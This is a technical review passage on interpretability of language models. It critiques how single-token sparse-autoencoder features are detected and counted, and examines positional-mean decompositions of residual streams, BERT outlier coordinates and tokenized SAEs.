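No feature in layer 0 can depend on context, so this layer can show what share of token-dependent features the criteria select. Excluding the features that never fire and the 50 or so positional ones, about 19,600 remain, and these depend on the token alone or on the token and its position. The criteria select 331 of them, or 1.7%. The share is low because the criteria select only single-token features, and a token-dependent feature can respond to many tokens, such as all those that begin with a space. Finding 16 single-token features in ten later layers is therefore not evidence that token-dependent features are rare there.

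The 331 features suggest that rare tokens are much less likely than others to have their own feature, while the most common tokens are only slightly less likely than those of middling frequency. There are about 24 features per thousand tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, 19 per thousand among the 1,000 most common tokens, and 2 per thousand among the rest. Cho and colleagues report a preference for tokens of middling frequency because two thirds of the features are for tokens in the middle range, but that range also contains nine times as many tokens as the most common group.

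### The gap ratio and the ideal token feature

The gap ratio seems to reject the features we most want to find. Suppose a feature fires at strength 5 on every " triangle" and on nothing else. If its list of 20 contains occurrences in text, all 20 are " triangle" at strength 5. The purity is 1, but the gap is (5 − 5)/5 = 0, so the feature fails. A feature that fires at 10 on one " triangle" and at 6 on the other 19 passes, although its activation evidently depends on something besides the token.

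The list may instead contain 20 different tokens, each with its highest activation. The gap would then make sense as a comparison between " triangle" and the token with the next-highest activation, but purity would not, because one word would have to fill 12 of the 20 places with different vocabulary entries. Cho and colleagues list a feature for " Manhattan" with a purity of 0.87, which would require about 17 spellings of Manhattan.

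Neither version fits the reported results. At layer 0, a token feature's activation varies only slightly with position, so if the list contained repeated occurrences, nearly all of the good token features there would have a gap close to zero. Yet 331 features passed. The gap may come from a list without repeats and the purity from a list with them, but the paper doesn't describe such a procedure.

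A safer measure would take the feature's mean activation on its best token, subtract its mean on the best token that isn't a variant of the same word, and divide the difference by the first mean. If the feature for " triangle" fires at 5 on every occurrence and at 2 on every " square", its next-best token, the result is 0.6, no matter how often either word appears.

### How strict the cut-offs are

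Cho and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3 for the gap seems lenient, although they describe their cut-offs as conservative. To see what gaps would arise by chance, they drew random proportions that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. With 20 tokens, the 99th percentile of the gap was 0.77, so a cut-off would have to be 0.77 for only 1% of random draws to pass. They point out that 0.3 is well below this value.

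If all sets of proportions are equally likely, about 35% of random draws have a gap above 0.3. The 99th percentile of the gap is then about 0.68, so Cho and colleagues probably used a more uneven distribution, in which an even larger share of draws would exceed 0.3.

The gap and purity requirements together leave 4,227 of GPT-2's features. The complete-word requirement cuts this to 364, but it has little to do with how closely a feature follows its token. A perfect detector for the fragment "leep" fails it, as does a perfect detector for "The" at the start of a text.

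The count also depends on the cut-offs and the data. Raising the cut-offs to 0.4 for the gap and 0.7 for purity leaves 148 features. With a later export from Neuronpedia, the original cut-offs gave 219 features when the list had five entries and 164 when it had ten, though Cho and colleagues caution that these counts aren't directly comparable with the 364. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions give the criteria some support, since they mention the top token for 64% of the selected features and only 8% of the others.

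### Percentages with the wrong denominator

Across the twelve layers of GPT-2, 364 of 294,912 features, or 0.12%, are single-token features. The paper's figure of 1.48% comes from dividing 364 by 24,576, which is the number of features in one layer. Its figure for layer 0 alone, 331 out of 24,576 or 1.35%, is correct.

The shares for Gemma 2 have the same problem. The paper's 0.47% for the 2B model is about 77 features across 26 layers, or 0.02% of the total, and its 0.14% for the 9B model is about 23 features across 42 layers, or 0.003%. After correction, the share still declines with model size, and more steeply.

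The decline at layer 0 is more doubtful. The paper reports shares of 1.35% for GPT-2, 0.50% for Gemma 2 2B and 0.01% for Gemma 2 9B. The 0.50% corresponds to 82 features, whereas only 77 features met the criteria in all layers of Gemma 2 2B combined. The 82 is the count from a different method, which compares the SAE's decoder vectors with the model's token embeddings. By that method, Gemma 2 9B has 76 features at layer 0, or 0.46%, so there is hardly any decline between the two Gemma models.

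### Detecting token features from weights

The method based on decoder vectors needs no activations. For each feature, it computes the cosine similarity between the decoder vector and every token embedding, and takes the token with the highest cosine as the feature's target. The gap ratio here is the difference between the two highest cosines divided by the highest, so cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.5. A feature counts as token-dependent if its gap ratio is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2.

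This method is defined to select at most 1% of a layer's features. In one of the paper's comparisons, most of the SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had between 0.92% and 1.00% single-token features, whatever their activation function. These percentages may be similar only because of the 1% limit.

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are concentrated at layer 0 in GPT-2 but spread over many layers in Gemma 2 2B. However, they identified these features from activations in GPT-2 and from decoder vectors in Gemma. The decoder-vector method selects up to 1% of the features in every layer, which tends to spread its selections across layers, so the two models may differ less than they appear to.

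In the later layers, the target token may not be the token the feature responds to. The Gemma models, like GPT-2, use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token. Near the end of the model, a decoder vector close to the embedding of " York" therefore raises the score of " York" as the next token, and the feature itself might fire on " New". *Universal Neurons* found that neurons that promote particular next tokens become common after the middle of GPT-2, so similar features would not be surprising.

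### The missing features in LlamaScope

Using the activation-based criteria, Cho and colleagues found almost no single-token features in LlamaScope. The share in GemmaScope was 46 times as high for models of similar size. An earlier version of the study, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, gave 46 as the ratio at layer 0 and presented it as a difference between training objectives. The newer paper lists training data, dictionary size, training recipe and the conversion from TopK as other possible causes.

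The reported ratio seems to depend on very few features. In a GemmaScope layer of 16,384 features, 0.14% is 23, and in a LlamaScope layer of 32,768, 0.003% is one. The ratio between these shares is exactly 46. If the reported ratio comes from these counts, finding one more feature in LlamaScope would have halved it.

The decoder-based method finds 2,872 single-token features in Llama 3.1 8B (0.27% of the total) and 3,759 in Gemma 2 9B (0.55%). The ratio between the two shares falls from 46 to 2. In layers 0 to 3, the share is even higher in LlamaScope, where it reaches the 1% ceiling at layer 1.

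Most of the apparent absence comes from the activation-based detector. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the decoder-based method, and attribute it to the conversion, which changed the distribution of activations. The remaining factor of 2 isn't a reliable estimate, because the decoder-based method has a ceiling and because Llama, unlike Gemma, has separate matrices for embeddings and next-token scores. The separate matrices could explain why the method finds only one feature in Llama's last layer but 141 in Gemma's.

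When 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens were run through Llama as a check, each of the 2,872 features fired on its target token at least once. This rules out features unrelated to their target, but it is a far weaker test than the 95% rule. Neurons A and B in the " weather" example would both pass it.

### What happens when a token feature is removed

Cho and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the model's output. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution $f_i w_i$ from the residual stream, where $w_i$ is its decoder vector. They then measured the change in the target token's logit, the score the model gives it as the *next* token. For comparison, they also removed other, randomly chosen features of similar strength.

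Removing single-token features lowered the target's logit significantly more than removing the others in 178 of 208 cases, where each case is one layer of one combination of model and SAE family. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in Gemma 3 1B.

The size of the effect varies widely. The median change was −0.0024 for GemmaScope on Gemma 2 2B, which lowers the odds of the target token by about 0.2%, and −0.37 for LlamaScope on Llama, which lowers them by 31%.

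If a feature fires on " dog", the experiment measures only whether the model becomes less likely to predict " dog" right after " dog", not whether it has lost track of the current word. Geometry alone should also produce some effect, at least in models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute output scores, because subtracting a vector that resembles the embedding of " dog" directly lowers the score of " dog".

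Cho and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing single-token features with others whose decoder vectors are about equally close to the target's embedding. Almost no such features exist, so they mostly used the closest available. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. At layer 1 of Llama, the logit fell by 1.9 for single-token features and by 1.3 for the closest others, even though these others were much less similar to the target. Geometry may therefore account for much of the effect there. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the falls were 0.48 and 0.04, so geometry can't account for much of the effect.

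The effect on the logit grows with depth, and in the last quarter of Gemma 2 2B it is 13 to 30 times as large as in the first. Disruption of later layers shrinks with depth, and in Gemma removing an early feature causes 4 to 16 times as much total disruption downstream as removing a late one. But with Gemma's 26 layers, an early layer has roughly eight times as many layers after it as a late one, so much of this difference may reflect the number of layers that can be disrupted.

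The SAE families differ as well. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues converted the altered vector directly into next-token scores, without running the remaining layers. In LlamaScope, the target's rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% in most of the Gemma SAEs and 91% in GemmaScope on Gemma 3 1B. They conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, because the rest of the vector still carries the token. That fits the ranks but is hard to reconcile with the drop in the final logit, which was larger for Llama than for any other model they list.

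Comparing SAEs on the same model and token is more informative. Cho and colleagues paired 627 features from GemmaScope with features for the same tokens in SAEs trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors. Removing the BatchTopK feature usually did more damage. For the fragment " al" at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the logit by 2.72, while removing the GemmaScope feature lowered it by 0.38.

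The activation function alone may not explain the difference, because another comparison gave the opposite result. Among SAEs of equal size at layer 1, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing TopK features. For TopK SAEs, the effect also depends on the number of active features. Removing a single-token feature lowered the logit by 0.15 on average with 25 features active at a time, but by only 0.04 with 100 active, perhaps because more features then jointly represent the token. An ablation result therefore describes a feature of a particular SAE, and another SAE trained on the same layer may divide the same token information differently.

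### Averages, top lists and weights

To identify which token a feature follows, researchers can average its activation on each token, look at the inputs that activate it most, or compare its weights with the token embeddings.

Averaging a feature's activation over all of a token's occurrences in text is the equivalent of the token score at GPT-2's input. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this average in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to examine features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. For each feature, they ranked tokens by their average in the reasoning texts and inserted the top few into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features responded, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

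The typical error of an average is that it hides how the activation varies. A mean of 2 could come from a feature that always fires at 2 on " wait", or from one that fires at 20 on a tenth of the occurrences. Rare tokens are another problem, as they are for variance shares. Ma and colleagues required pairs of tokens to occur at least three times, but their ranking of single tokens had no such minimum. Inserting the tokens afterwards protects against both errors to some extent, because a token that ranked highly by luck, or only because of its context, is unlikely to activate the feature in unrelated text. (Some of their insertions also included the words that usually come before the token, so not every feature that responded does so to the token alone.)

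A top-activation list is quick to read and easy to get from Neuronpedia, but it contains only a feature's strongest activations. If a feature fires at 10 on 100 occurrences of " triangle" and at 1 on 50,000 other tokens, all 20 entries in its list are " triangle", though the word accounts for only 0.2% of the feature's activations. Each weak activation may matter little, but their sum is 50 times the sum of those on " triangle".

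Using the weights takes the least compute when there are millions of features, and it is the only method that doesn't depend on a sample of text. It typically goes wrong when what a unit writes differs from what it responds to. It would miss most of OPT's token detectors, because they suppress the tokens they detect, and late in a model it may pick out features that predict a token instead of detecting it.

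All three methods can wrongly suggest that a feature follows token identity. Suppose a feature fires at 4 on " court" in legal texts, which account for half of the word's occurrences, and never fires on " court" when it means a tennis court. Its highest average is for " court", its top 20 inputs are all " court", and its decoder vector may well be close to the embedding of " court". But the feature doesn't fire on half of the word's occurrences, and one only sees this by starting from the token and counting how often the feature fires.

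## Splitting whole activation vectors into position and content

Searching through neurons or SAE features finds only what a single unit follows. Averaging the residual stream vectors themselves requires no units at all. Song and Zhong took one average over texts at each position and another over positions within each text, and wrote the vector at position $i$ of text $s$ as

$$x_{s,i} = m + p_i + c_s + r_{s,i}$$

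For $N$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the parts are

$$m = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{s,i} x_{s,i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} x_{s,i} - m, \qquad c_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} x_{s,i} - m$$

and $r_{s,i}$ is the remainder. Here $m$ is the global mean, $p_i$ is the positional mean vector, and $c_s$ is the text mean. Any table of vectors splits this way, even a table of random numbers, so the fact that the parts add up is no evidence about a model. The evidence has to come from the size and shape of the parts.

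### Two texts of two tokens

Suppose text A is " dog law", text B is " law dog", and each vector has two numbers.

| Text, position, token | Vector | $m$ | $p_i$ | $c_s$ | $r_{s,i}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0, " dog" | (8, 6) | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A, 1, " law" | (2, 4) | (5, 4) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| B, 0, " law" | (6, 2) | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
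| B, 1, " dog" | (4, 4) | (5, 4) | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |

The four vectors average (5, 4). The two at position 0 average (7, 4), so $p_0$ is (2, 0). The two in text A average (5, 5), so its text mean is (0, 1). Subtracting the overall average, $p_0$ and the text mean from (8, 6) leaves (1, 1).

The remainder is (1, 1) for " dog" and (−1, −1) for " law" in both texts, so it contains all the information about token identity. The text means differ, but they contain no information about the tokens because both texts have the same words.

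### The text mean is not a token effect

In the formula, $c_s$ is a single vector for a whole text, shared by " flour" and the comma after it, so it doesn't represent individual tokens. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder isn't negligible and contains token-specific information, which they did not study in depth.

Text means are more similar for sequences from the same document. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity is 0.44, compared with 0.10 for sequences from different documents. Song and Zhong interpret these clusters as topics, but sequences from one document also share names, style and formatting.

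In a model that doesn't put BOS at the start, the text mean may depend on the first token. Ruscio and colleagues found heads in Qwen that attend almost entirely to position 0 and whose output at position 64 changes with the token at position 0. If a head writes the same output at all later positions, averaging over positions includes that output in the text mean.

To separate out token identity, one can add a mean for each token:

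$$x_{s,i} = m + p_i + e_{t} + c_s + r_{s,i}$$

where $t$ is the token at position $i$ of text $s$. In the example, averaging the old remainder over each token gives $e_{\text{dog}} = (1,1)$ and $e_{\text{law}} = (-1,-1)$, and the new remainder is zero.

This works because each token occurs once at each position and once in each text. If we change text B to " law law", its second vector becomes (2, 2), and the original formula gives $p_0 = (2.5, 0.5)$, a text mean of (0.5, 1.5) for text A, and a remainder of (0.5, 0.5) for " dog". Each of these includes (0.5, 0.5) of the token's effect. $p_0$ includes some of it because " dog" now occurs only at position 0, and text A's mean does because only text A contains " dog".

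So the tokens have to be balanced across both positions and texts. Starting each sample at a random point in a longer text balances them across positions, but a recipe and a court ruling will still use different words. If " flour" makes up 10% of a recipe, the recipe's text mean absorbs about a tenth of the effect of " flour", and averaging the remainder afterwards recovers only the other nine tenths.

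The remedy is to fit all the means together by least squares. One can do this by subtracting the current position and text estimates from each activation, averaging the remainder for each token, updating the position and text estimates in the same way, and repeating until the estimates stop changing. Tokens such as " the" occur in nearly every text, so they let the fit separate differences between texts from differences between tokens. A token with only a few occurrences still gets an unreliable mean, as it does in a variance split.

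The simplest alternative is to average a token's vectors and ignore everything else. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) call this average the token's centroid in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They also averaged each head's attention from one token type to another. They could then follow the centroids from the input embeddings through the layers by using the average attention in place of the real attention. They did this without fitting any parameters, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B.

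A token's centroid reflects both the token itself and the contexts it usually appears in. For example, " flour" occurs mostly in recipes, so its centroid includes some of what recipes have in common. Centroids mostly exclude position. When Adler and colleagues ranked heads by how far their output departs from what the averages predict, positional heads ranked highly, as did heads that use the context.

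### A smooth curve in about ten dimensions

Song and Zhong applied their split to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, using sequences of 512 tokens. BERT is an encoder from Google with a learned embedding for each position, BLOOM is a multilingual model that weakens attention with distance, and Llama 2 is a model from Meta that uses rotary position embeddings. The values below are averages over layers.

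| Model and text | Dimensions of the positional means | Relative size | Cosine with text means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT, OpenWebText | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM, OpenWebText | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, OpenWebText | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2, WikiText | 8.7 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2, GitHub | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The first column gives the estimated number of directions that stand out from noise. It ranges from about 9 to 13, although the vectors have 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The positional means often form a spiral when plotted along their main directions, with neighbouring positions next to each other.

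Song and Zhong measured smoothness by taking the cosine between every pair of positional means and splitting the resulting table into waves of different frequencies. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the table's squared size. They also proved that a smooth table must be close to one with few dimensions and low frequencies. The low dimension and low frequencies therefore largely follow from neighbouring positions having similar averages.

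The curve persists on text unlike the training data. GPT-2 was trained on web text, and on code from GitHub its curve had 11.5 dimensions, with 99.5% of the table in low frequencies. On the same kind of data, BERT's curve had 12.5 dimensions, with 70.2% in low frequencies. BLOOM's training data included code, so Song and Zhong tested it on random tokens, where its curve had 10.4 dimensions, with 95.6% in low frequencies. This test is the most informative because random tokens have no typical openings or topics. For a small model trained on Shakespeare and tested on Wikipedia text, the figures were 5.4 dimensions and 84.0%.

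The relative size is less stable than the shape. At layer 8 of GPT-2, it is 0.97 on web text but 0.49 on code. The measure compares position with everything else in the vectors, so the lower value may only mean that code varies more in its content.

Song and Zhong found a jagged curve in a small model they trained to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits, written as strings such as "12345+67890=". Low frequencies accounted for only about half of the table. The model was over 99% accurate on the lengths it was trained on, but 8% to 33% accurate on shorter numbers. Song and Zhong suspect the lack of smoothness limits arithmetic performance. A version with rotary encoding also had a jagged curve and also failed on shorter numbers.

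However, token identity could produce some of this jaggedness. The plus sign is equally likely to appear at each of positions 5 to 10, so the average at position 5 includes a sixth of the plus sign's effect on the activations, while the average at position 4 includes none. The positional means would therefore jump between positions 4 and 5 even if the model's position signal were smooth. Also fitting a mean for each character would help show how much of the jump is due to position.

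### Relative size is not a share of variance

A relative size of 0.84 sounds as though position accounts for most of the vector. The measure is a ratio of operator norms:

$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_{\text{op}}}{\lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}}$$

Here $M$ contains all the vectors with $m$ subtracted, and $P$ contains the positional mean vector for each of them. The operator norm measures the size of a set of vectors only along the direction where the set is largest.

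Suppose position contributes ±3 along one direction, for a variance of 9, and content has a variance of 4 along each of 100 other directions. The positional direction has the largest variance, so the ratio is 3/3 = 1, but position accounts for only 9/409 of the total variance, or about 2%.

The largest direction can be nearly this small in real models. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B it has only about 3% of the variance, excluding the first position. Even with a ratio of 1, the strongest positional direction there would account for at most about 3%.

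The average over layers also obscures a steep decline in the later layers. On web text, the ratio in GPT-2 is above 0.97 up to layer 8, then drops to 0.63 at layer 10 and 0.08 at the last layer. Song and Zhong list the final layer among the artefacts they removed, but their layer-by-layer values average 0.84 only if that layer is included, and about 0.90 if it is not.

They also removed the first token, because attention concentrates on it and it distorts the measurements. This removes the extreme vectors in GPT-2 but may not have done so in Llama 2. On OpenWebText, a single direction there accounts for at least 95% of the squared size of the positional means in every layer they list except the input and the last. The relative size of these means jumps from 0.04 at the input to 0.15 at the next layer and then hardly changes.

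A few extreme vectors outside the first position would produce this pattern. If one text in 50 has a vector 100 times the usual length at position 20, the average at position 20 includes a component twice as long as an ordinary vector. The estimate of nine dimensions could still be right, because it includes every direction that stands out from noise, even those much smaller than the largest. But the relative size of 0.14 may then depend more on where the extreme vectors happened to fall than on how Llama 2 represents position.

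### What is left of "nearly orthogonal" in Llama 2

Song and Zhong describe the positional means and the text means as nearly orthogonal, and give about 0.1 as the cosine expected by chance. GPT-2 and BERT are below this, at 0.05 (87 degrees). Llama 2 is above it on all three datasets, with cosines including 0.19 (79 degrees) and 0.32 (72 degrees).

The paper calls the measure an average in one place but defines it as the maximum over all pairs in another, and the chance level depends on which is meant. The average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.03 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.01 in Llama 2's 4,096. The largest cosine among millions of random pairs would be higher, but still below 0.1 in Llama 2. Llama 2 is therefore above chance under both definitions, while GPT-2 is slightly above chance if the measure is an average and far below it if the measure is a maximum.

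In Llama 2 the cosine also varies from layer to layer, with a standard deviation of 0.24 on OpenWebText, which is larger than its mean. Extreme vectors could explain this too. An extreme vector pulls its text's mean in the same direction as the positional mean, so the two means would overlap even if ordinary position and content didn't. Removing vectors more than, say, five times the median length and repeating the calculation would test this. Until someone does, "nearly orthogonal" describes GPT-2 and BERT, but is at best a loose approximation for Llama 2.

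### Outlier coordinates in BERT

Work on BERT had already connected extreme values with position. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found that coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT's vectors. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector.

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to the positional embeddings. In BERT, only the embedding of the first position has an extreme value at coordinate 557. The model then normalises every vector and multiplies it by the same learned factors, and the factor for this coordinate is among the largest. They argue that this spreads the outlier to all tokens.

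They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without positional embeddings, and only the model with positional embeddings developed outliers. The comparison isn't clean, because the model without them barely worked as a language model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354, against 4.3 for the model with them.

Setting the outliers to zero made the vectors of unrelated words much less similar. It also slightly raised scores on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa.

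But a coordinate that originates in a positional embedding doesn't necessarily carry position in later layers. If it has nearly the same value at every token, it belongs to the global mean $m$ and contributes almost nothing to $p_i$. Luo and colleagues report that the outliers contribute most to a probe for position, but they measured contribution as the size of weight times value, and their probe had no constant term. A large coordinate that hardly varies can substitute for the missing constant, and would then score highly without containing any information about position. Removing such coordinates therefore doesn't necessarily remove position.

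### Splitting attention scores

An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one vector by a matrix $W$ and taking the dot product with the other. If one leaves out the global mean and writes each vector as position plus content, $x = p + v$ with $v = c + r$, the score has four parts:

$$x^\top W x' = p^\top W p' + p^\top W v' + v^\top W p' + v^\top W v'$$

Note that "content" here means everything other than position and the global mean, including token identity.

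The split is exact for the scores but not for the attention weights, because the weights depend on the exponentials of the scores. GPT-2 also rescales each vector before passing it to a head, so reproducing the real scores requires multiplying every part of a vector by the factor the model used for the whole vector.

Song and Zhong applied the split to three attention patterns that occur when a model continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains " New York" at positions 11 and 12, and " New" again at position 40. One kind of head attends from the second " New" to the first, at position 11. Another attends to a neighbouring token, such as the one at position 39. A third attends to " York" at position 12, which lets the model predict " York" again.

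In Song and Zhong's examples, the position-position part accounts for attention to neighbours, while the content-content part accounts for attention to the identical token and to the token after it. Content can account for attention from " New" to an earlier " York" because an earlier head can write into the vector at " York" that the previous token was " New", and a later head can match on that. Song and Zhong conclude that the later head matches token information and doesn't rely on a memorised distance.

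These plots cover only selected heads, so they don't show how common each pattern is. But for the position-position part, with the global mean added back to the positional means, more than 43% of GPT-2's heads had their highest score at the current token for more than 80% of positions. Since the positional means change smoothly, nearby tokens also get high scores, which may be why many heads attend locally.

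In a rotary model, the formula still holds if $W$ includes the rotation, but the content-content part then also depends on distance. A small position-position part therefore doesn't mean the head ignores position.

### Positional means in rotary models

Dong and colleagues made the most extensive later use of the method. They split each activation into only two parts, the average at its position and the remainder. In Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, which all use rotary position embeddings, the averages after the first layer were distinct only at the first few positions, as in their TinyLlama variants.

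One TinyLlama model had no positional encoding and let each token attend to at most 512 earlier tokens. Each layer after the first made about 512 more positions distinct, which is as far as information can travel in one layer.

They also removed the positional averages from the queries and keys and recalculated the attention scores. The high scores for the first tokens dropped sharply in TinyLlama both with and without rotary encoding. With rotary encoding, the scores also decayed less with distance, even though the rotation was still applied. So the decay comes partly from the stream, not just from the rotation.

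If every text begins with BOS, removing the average at position 0 removes the whole vector for BOS. Some of the effect on the first tokens is therefore probably due to BOS itself, since the high attention moved with BOS when Ruscio and colleagues changed its position.

*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) looks at individual coordinates instead of whole vectors, and reports that some coordinates in the rotary model Mistral 7B rise or fall steadily with position. Lowering the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600 by 200 barely affected these coordinates, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 tokens changed the coordinates considerably. This suggests that the positional signal comes mainly from the causal mask rather than the rotation.

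### How to subtract positional means

The calculation needs one pass over a sample of texts:

```
total = zeros(T, d)
for batch in texts:                   # every text fills all T positions
    total += residual(batch).sum(0)   # add up over texts

pos_avg = total / n_texts
m = pos_avg[1:].mean(0)               # leave out position 0
p = pos_avg - m
x_clean = x[:, 1:] - p[1:]
```

As with estimates for single features, it is best to start each text at a random point and to filter out extreme vectors beyond position 0.

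Averaging over more texts reduces the noise in the positional mean. If the vectors at a position typically lie 50 away from their average, the average over 10,000 texts is off by about 0.5, which is minor for a positional mean of length 20 but serious for one of length 1. Computing $p$ separately from two halves of the sample and comparing the results shows which case applies.

Subtracting $p_i$ leaves the global mean $m$ in place, so the result is still roughly in the range of inputs that later layers or an SAE normally receive. Subtracting the whole average $m + p_i$ also removes $m$, which can have quite different effects in experiments that change the model's activations.

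One can also project out the ten or so directions that the positional means span, but this also removes any content in those directions. The loss may be small in GPT-2, where the two kinds of mean hardly overlap, but could be larger in Llama 2. Subtracting the mean for each token's position avoids this loss, and is possible because the position is known.

The means apply only to the positions used to estimate them. When Dong and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on texts twice as long as its 8,192-token window, the similarity between positional means inside and beyond the window fell to 0.30. Extrapolating the means past the window would therefore result in subtracting the wrong vectors.

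After subtraction, the average vector is the same at every position. A linear probe fitted by least squares then can't predict position at all on the texts used for the averages, and should do little better on similar texts. But subtraction removes only the average effect of position, not its interaction with content. Suppose a coordinate distinguishes French from English texts, with values of +1 and −1 at position 5 and +4 and −4 at position 100. If the two languages are equally common, the coordinate averages zero at both positions, so subtraction leaves it unchanged. Its magnitude still depends on position, and a nonlinear probe or a feature with a threshold at 2 could detect the difference.

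Real models show changes of this kind. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, the task and the current token together explain more of the variance at later positions in the context, as the model infers the task. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that vectors at later positions are harder to reconstruct, possibly because more features are active there. Subtracting one fixed vector per position can't remove either effect, because it shifts all the vectors at a position equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

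## Taking token identity out before learning features

Subtracting positional means removes position from the vectors before the search for features. Researchers have tried to do the same with token identity, mainly because so many of an ordinary SAE's features represent it.

The training loss averages the error over all tokens with equal weight, as *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes, so the value of a feature depends on how often it helps as well as how much. Suppose " the" makes up 4% of the text, and one feature lowers the squared error by 20 each time the word occurs. That feature lowers the average error by 0.8. A feature for French poetry that lowers the error by 100, but only on one token in 10,000, would lower the average by 0.01.

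*Tokenized SAEs*, by Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm, reports that many short token sequences in web text are over a million times as common as an arbitrary one. The current token also makes up a large part of each vector. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the last vector of each of about 38,000 texts with the vectors that single tokens produce with only BOS before them. In every layer and model they tested, the closest match was the text's last token over 20% of the time (ignoring capitals and spaces), even though the vocabularies have at least 50,000 tokens.

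In Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, the error on a single token falls as the token's frequency rises, and frequent tokens activate fewer features. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the features in SAEs of this size reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. (The two groups overlap.)

### A lookup table with one vector per token

Their remedy is to give the SAE the current token for free. A lookup table holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the SAE adds the current token's vector to its output:

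$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The dictionary only has to reconstruct the part of the vector that the table doesn't. The encoder is unchanged and still receives the whole vector, so computing a feature's activation doesn't require the table. A feature can therefore still respond to a token, though doing so improves the reconstruction less than it would without the table.

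In the forum discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, a commenter suggested also subtracting the token's vector from the encoder's input. Dooms and Wilhelm had already trained SAEs whose encoders could not use the token directions. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on " Golden", " Gate" and " Bridge" if the right words come before them. Without the token directions, such features tended not to fire on these words, which made them harder to interpret.

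The table may not contain average token effects. If no features were active, the best vector for a token would be the average of its residual stream vectors minus $b_{\text{dec}}$, which is the token's centroid apart from a constant. But the table trains together with the dictionary, so it can learn a different vector. Suppose " court" has a component of 4 along some direction in legal texts and 0 in tennis reports, and that both are equally common. If the table supplies the average, 2, the dictionary has to add 2 in legal texts and subtract 2 in tennis reports, which takes two features because activations can't be negative. If the table supplies 0, the dictionary needs only one feature, which fires at 4 in legal texts.

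The starting values matter a good deal. Dooms and Wilhelm run each token through the model alone after BOS, and record the resulting vector $A(\text{BOS}, t)$. They then set

$$W_{\text{lookup}}(t) = \alpha\,A(\text{BOS},t), \qquad W_{\text{enc}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. An encoder that starts as the transposed decoder roughly copies its input from the outset, so adding the full token vector on top would count the token twice. All the recorded vectors come from position 1, and they therefore share whatever the model adds at that position. The shared part does little harm, since $b_{\text{dec}}$ can cancel it.

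Each table entry changes only when its token occurs, so the table also needs a higher learning rate, up to 100 times that of the rest of the SAE.

During training, the balance $\alpha$ moved to about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and 0.45 in those of Pythia 1.4B. These numbers depend on the starting value of $\alpha$, so they can't be read directly as the token's share of the vector. According to the discussion of *Tokenized SAEs*, one run may settle near 0.3 while another, started from a different value, rises toward 0.5 and reaches a better loss.

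### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dooms and Wilhelm compared TopK SAEs with and without the table on layers 5 to 11 of GPT-2 small, using 12,288 features with 30 active at a time. The tokenized SAEs reached the ordinary SAEs' final error six to ten times faster, or about eight times faster in a typical layer. At layer 8, they matched the ordinary SAEs' reconstruction with about 25% fewer active features.

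Some of the speed comes from initializing the table with 50,257 vectors taken directly from the model. The speed is useful to anyone who trains SAEs, but it isn't evidence that the remaining features are free of token identity.

In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the real vector with the SAE's output raises the model's prediction loss. The table reduced this rise from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16, and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. The reduction is about 3 percentage points at each layer, which is 41% of the rise at layer 12 but only 22% at layer 20. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the values could differ with longer training.

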